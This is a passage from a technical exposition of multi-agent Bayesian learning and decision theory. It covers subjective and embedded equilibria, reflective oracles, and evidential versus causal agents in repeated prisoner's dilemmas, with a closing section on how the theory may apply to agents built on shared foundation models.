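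Wrong beliefs about untried moves matter little here, because we can make them true by changing the other agent's policy without changing what happens. Suppose Ann always cooperates because she wrongly thinks that Bob would punish a defection. If we change Bob's policy so that he would punish one, the history stays the same because Ann never defects, but her policy is now a best reply to his. This works only if Bob can see her defect and if Ann is wrong about Bob's later moves, not about her own payoffs.

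*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* applies the theorem to the earlier example of players who cooperate until a set step or the first defection. Each player gets 3/4 for mutual cooperation and 1/4 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and its opponent gets 0. The best reply is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a player who is sure that the opponent will cooperate this round should cooperate if the chance of a defection in the next round is below about 63%. Eventually the players either both cooperate forever or both defect forever, depending on their priors.

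### False beliefs about untried moves

In more general worlds, agents may see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards from their percepts. Each agent then has its own private history, which works like the private messages in the correlated equilibrium that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. At a crossroads, for example, each driver sees only one traffic light, but the lights are linked, so each driver does best to obey. In 1995 Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach a subjective version of this equilibrium.

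The step from subjective to true equilibrium no longer works, because agents can now be wrong about rewards. Consider a player who keeps cooperating with a constant defector and gets 0 each time. If the player knows the rewards, it switches to defecting, which gives at least 1, but if it has to learn them, it may believe that defecting also gives 0 and never find out otherwise. This is the effect of a dogmatic prior in a multi-agent setting.

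Meulemans and colleagues show that for any environment and any deterministic policies for the agents in it, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective equilibrium (Proposition 4.29). So even if we know that agents have reached such an equilibrium, we can infer almost nothing about their behaviour unless we also know something about their beliefs.

Thompson sampling avoids this problem because an agent that acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time tries moves that an ordinary Bayesian agent would consider too risky. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that if all agents do this, using hypotheses built with a reflective oracle, they converge to an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium for every $\epsilon$ in any unknown computable multi-agent environment. As with BayesExp, this exploration can do lasting damage.

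### Equilibria in which a move is evidence

Meulemans and colleagues define the subjective embedded equilibrium for agents that model universes and use the action-evidential rule. As before, each agent makes a best reply to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens. But here an agent's prediction of the others' present moves may depend on its own move. In each of its hypotheses about a repeated game, the players still choose independently in every round, given the history. The dependence comes only from the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

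An agent that is certain to cooperate has no defined prediction of what would happen if it defected. Meulemans and colleagues get this prediction as a limit. Suppose an agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of $1-\epsilon$ and mutual defection a probability of $\epsilon$. For any positive $\epsilon$, the agent predicts that if it defects, its opponent will too, so the prediction is the same in the limit as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. The agent therefore values defecting at 1 and cooperating at 2. Both players cooperate, and nothing they observe contradicts their beliefs.

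The definition implies a simple test for a game played once with known payoffs. A pair of definite moves can be a subjective embedded equilibrium unless some player has another move that is sure to pay more than it now gets. The last column of this table is for agents that have to learn the rewards:

| Outcome of one prisoner's dilemma | Nash | Subjective embedded, payoffs known | Subjective, rewards unknown |
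|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | no | yes | yes |
| Both defect | yes | yes | yes |
| One cooperates, the other defects | no | no | yes |

Coupled beliefs can also keep agents in a bad outcome. Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor with two lanes. If they choose different lanes, each gets a payoff of 1. If both take the left lane, they bump gently and get 0.1 each, and if both take the right lane, they crash and get 0. Both take the left lane because each believes that if it switched, the other would switch too. If the robots are in fact unrelated, either one could get 1 by switching lanes. This outcome can therefore be a subjective embedded equilibrium even though it is not a Nash equilibrium.

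The embedded equilibrium is meant to be more objective. All agents know each other's policies and share one distribution $q$ over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related, for example through common genes or a common design. If $\upsilon_i$ is the true universe as agent $i$ experiences it, the agent predicts its next percept with

$$p(e\mid ha)=\begin{cases}\upsilon_i(e\mid ha) & \text{if } \upsilon_i(ha)>0\\ q(e\mid ha) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

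So the agents predict correctly what follows events that can happen, and use $q$ to predict what would follow events that never do. Each agent's policy must be a best reply to these predictions. Suppose both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which gives each a payoff of 2. Neither ever defects, so the expected payoff of defecting depends on $q$. If a defector meets another defector with probability $s$ under $q$, that payoff is $3-2s$. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when $s$ is at least one half.

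In an embedded equilibrium, unlike in a correlated equilibrium, an agent that considers an unusual move also changes its opinion of what the others are doing now. Drivers obeying traffic lights are an example of a correlated equilibrium. A driver who runs a red light doesn't expect the other driver's light to change as a result, or take running it as evidence that the other driver will run one too.

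Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable $q$, and every embedded equilibrium is a subjective embedded equilibrium. But some subjective embedded equilibria produce histories that no embedded equilibrium can. Kalai and Lehrer's repair doesn't work here because a player's belief may be about the other player's move in the same round, and Bob can't react to a defection he hasn't seen yet.

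### Two copies that don't know they are copies

In Meulemans and colleagues' main example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Their discount factor is zero, so each cares only about the current round, and threats and promises have no effect. Each agent assigns prior probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other player is an exact copy of itself. It assigns the remaining $1-\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other player's policy is drawn independently from the same prior over deterministic policies.

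Let $\beta$ be an agent's current probability that the other player is a copy, and $c$ the chance that an independent player would cooperate now. After a history in which the players have always matched, the two moves are worth

$$\text{cooperate: } 2\big(\beta+(1-\beta)c\big), \qquad \text{defect: } 1+2(1-\beta)c$$

The difference is $2\beta-1$, so the agent cooperates when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. At first it may defect, and so will its copy. But each matching round is evidence for the copy hypothesis, because a copy always matches and an independent player may not. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects for $k$ rounds against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection,

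$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

As an illustration, suppose that a tenth of the prior weight is on policies that always defect against a defector, and that each round of defection rules out half of the rest. Then $m_k = 0.1+0.9\times 2^{-k}$. With $\alpha=0.2$, the agents play as follows:

| Round | Probability that the other is a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | defect |
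| 2 | 0.31 | defect |
| 3 | 0.43 | defect |
| 4 | 0.54 | cooperate |

After round 4 the probability is at least 0.81 and never falls again, so the agents cooperate forever. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, they cooperate from the start. If $\alpha$ is below about 0.09, they defect forever, because $m_k$ never falls below 0.1 and $\beta$ never reaches 1/2. Both kinds of behaviour are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the prior.

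Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior supports a large $\alpha$, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. Their argument is a reason to take the copy hypothesis seriously, but it doesn't determine $\alpha$, which also depends on the reference machine.

### What the theorems guarantee

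The main convergence results of Meulemans and colleagues parallel Kalai and Lehrer's. All of them assume a grain of truth, and those for agents that model universes also assume a grain of uncertainty.

| Setting | Agents that model environments | Agents that model universes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games, all moves visible | near-Nash play | $\epsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium |
| The same, with identical mixtures | near-Nash play | close to an $\epsilon$-embedded equilibrium |
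| General environments | $\epsilon$-subjective correlated equilibrium | $\epsilon$-subjective correlated embedded equilibrium |

The objective version also requires all agents to use the same mixture, so that they agree about what an untried move would indicate. The two copies meet this condition, but strangers with different priors are not guaranteed to. With uncoupled priors, the agents in a repeated game converge to near-Nash play, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would predict.

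In general environments, the subjective equilibria of the two kinds of agent become mathematically the same. An ordinary agent can include an environment in which the other player copies its move. Meulemans and colleagues give this environment a prior weight of $\alpha$, and the agent then starts to cooperate under the same condition as before, but it thinks that its cooperation causes the other player's. They consider this environment ad hoc and a large weight for it hard to justify. That seems too strict for a universal agent, since "the other's move equals mine" is a very short rule. The objective equilibria still differ, because a Nash equilibrium uses the true causal structure, in which defecting doesn't change the other player's move.

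The results also apply to universal agents. Agents that use the same reflective oracle and plan their whole future converge to the equilibrium in the last row of the table. Agents that use the reflective universal inductor converge to an approximate version of it, provided they look further and further ahead.

A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead may never come to act like a full planner, even with a grain of truth. Theorem 5.33 constructs a computable environment and a reference machine for which this happens. The theorem also covers Self-AIXI, so it refutes the conjecture that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy in all but exotic cases.

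### Whether learning removes the link

If an agent learns exactly how the other player behaves, its own move should tell it nothing more. In a repeated game this is true of every move the agent keeps making. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent's mixture $\rho$ and the true universe $\upsilon$ give to any future event. Then, for a move $a$ by the agent and a move $e$ by the other player,

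$$\big|\rho(e\mid ha)-\upsilon(e\mid ha)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2D}{\upsilon(a\mid h)}$$

With a grain of truth, $D$ goes to zero. If the agent defects a tenth of the time and $D$ is 0.001, its forecast after a defection is off by at most 0.02. In the true universe the players move independently given the history, so the forecast becomes nearly the same whichever move the agent makes. The bound does not limit the forecast's error after a move with probability zero. A false link can therefore last only for moves the agent makes more and more rarely or not at all.

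Mutual cooperation survives in the example for this reason. The agents stop defecting, so they never learn what would accompany a defection. They also never become certain that they are copies, because an independent player that happened to follow the same policy would fit the history just as well. The probability they assign to such a player therefore always depends on the prior.

So the belief that supports cooperation is a belief about an untried move, like the belief that keeps the exploited cooperator cooperating. Exploration would test both. Suppose each copy defects by accident in 1% of rounds, independently of the other. On average, one of them will defect alone within about 50 rounds. This contradicts the agents' hypothesis that they face an exact copy, so both drop it and defect from then on. The definition of the embedded equilibrium has the same consequence, because it uses $q$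 only for moves of probability zero. In a repeated game, any embedded equilibrium in which every move always has a positive probability is therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

Whether exploration corrects an error here is debatable. If two deterministic copies have the same history, a deliberate defection by one would come with a defection by the other. An accidental defection need not, so it doesn't show what would follow from a deliberate one, just as random two-boxing in Newcomb's problem doesn't show what would follow from deliberate two-boxing. The copies could avoid this by using the same random numbers to choose their exploratory moves, so that their accidents match. Meulemans and colleagues hope to adapt Thompson sampling to their agents and prove convergence to embedded equilibria in general environments. If such agents sample independently, they might lose the cooperation along with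 the false beliefs.

### How a shared oracle selects an equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, agents that reason with a reflective oracle may depend on the oracle to choose one. Suppose two causal agents know each other's programs and want to meet. Each can go left or right and gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Each asks the oracle whether going right is worth more than going left, and goes right if the answer is yes.

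If the second agent goes right with probability $y$, going right is worth $y$ to the first agent and going left is worth $1-y$. When $y$ is above one half, the oracle must answer yes, so the first agent always goes right, and by the same argument the second does too. When $y$ is below one half, both always go left. When $y$ is one half, the oracle may answer at random, which is consistent if it gives both agents even odds. Three sets of answers are therefore correct, and they match the game's three Nash equilibria. In the random equilibrium, the agents go in different directions half the time.

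So the choice of oracle decides where the agents meet, and if its answers are definite, they coordinate without communicating. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency" and list it as a limitation of their theory that also applies to the reflective universal inductor. If the two agents used different oracles, one might be sure they would meet on the left and the other sure they would meet on the right. Meulemans and colleagues think it will be challenging to find a way for agents to predict each other approximately without a shared fixed point, and they leave this problem to later work.

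In a single prisoner's dilemma between causal agents, only one set of oracle answers is correct, because defecting gives each agent a higher reward whatever the other does. If the agents are evidential, the prior can make cooperation possible.

### An evidential agent against a causal one

In the example with $\alpha=0.2$, suppose the second player is a causal agent that cares only about the current round, so it always defects. The evidential agent also defects in the first three rounds, and it takes the matching moves as evidence that it faces a copy of itself. In round 4 it cooperates and gets 0, while the causal agent gets 3. A copy could not have defected alone, so the evidential agent drops the hypothesis and defects forever, having lost 1 point by its mistake. An agent whose prior also allowed for imperfect copies might make the same mistake several times.

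Single meetings with strangers are riskier for evidential agents. Suppose that a share $s$ of a large population are identical evidential agents and the rest are causal agents. They meet at random for one round and can't tell which type they have met. An evidential agent expects $2s$ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if $s$ is above one half. At $s=0.8$, evidential agents average 1.6, more than the 1 they would get if everybody defected, but causal agents average 2.6 because they benefit from the others' cooperation. If the more successful type became more common, the evidential share would fall until cooperation stopped. If the agents could recognise each other first, evidential agents would cooperate among themselves and defect against causal agents, and would then average more than them.

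Meulemans and colleagues argue that the causal theory is right for an agent that is separate from the system it models. An embedded agent's decision is part of that system, so they think the agent throws away useful evidence if it treats the decision as an outside intervention. The mixed population supports only part of this argument. The evidence helps an evidential agent predict its copies, but the causal agents earn more without using it.

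### Systems built on foundation models

Meulemans and colleagues think their theory bears on AI agents built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. Such a model predicts the next item in a sequence, whether that is an observation or one of the agent's own actions, so it works somewhat like a mixture over universes. They suggest that large numbers of agents that share a base model could use their similarity to coordinate with very little communication.

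A trained model also returns a prediction every time, so it doesn't get stuck when two agents predict each other. If the prediction is imperfect, the agent can reason explicitly for a few steps about what the other expects it to do. This gives the agent no new information, but the extra computation may bring its prediction closer to the ideal one.

The resemblance is weaker in how the agents learn. The agents in the theorems update exact probabilities over one unbroken life, whereas developers usually train foundation models by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes, after which the model adapts within its current context. A model that fits recent data too closely may fail to predict how other learning agents will change. Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem to train neural networks that reliably approximate Bayesian prediction with a simplicity prior. Any practical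 system will also probably lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how quickly this shrinks the benefits. Their convergence theorems cover agents that plan in specific ways, not agents that choose actions by reasoning in text.

The bound on lasting links suggests that similarity would matter most when agents first meet. At that point, two agents built on the same model know little about each other's policies, or even about how they themselves will behave in a new situation, so each one's choice can be evidence about the other's. After many meetings, each can predict the other from the record of past meetings. If they also sample their outputs at random and independently, each will see what the other does when its own choice varies, and the link between their choices should fade.
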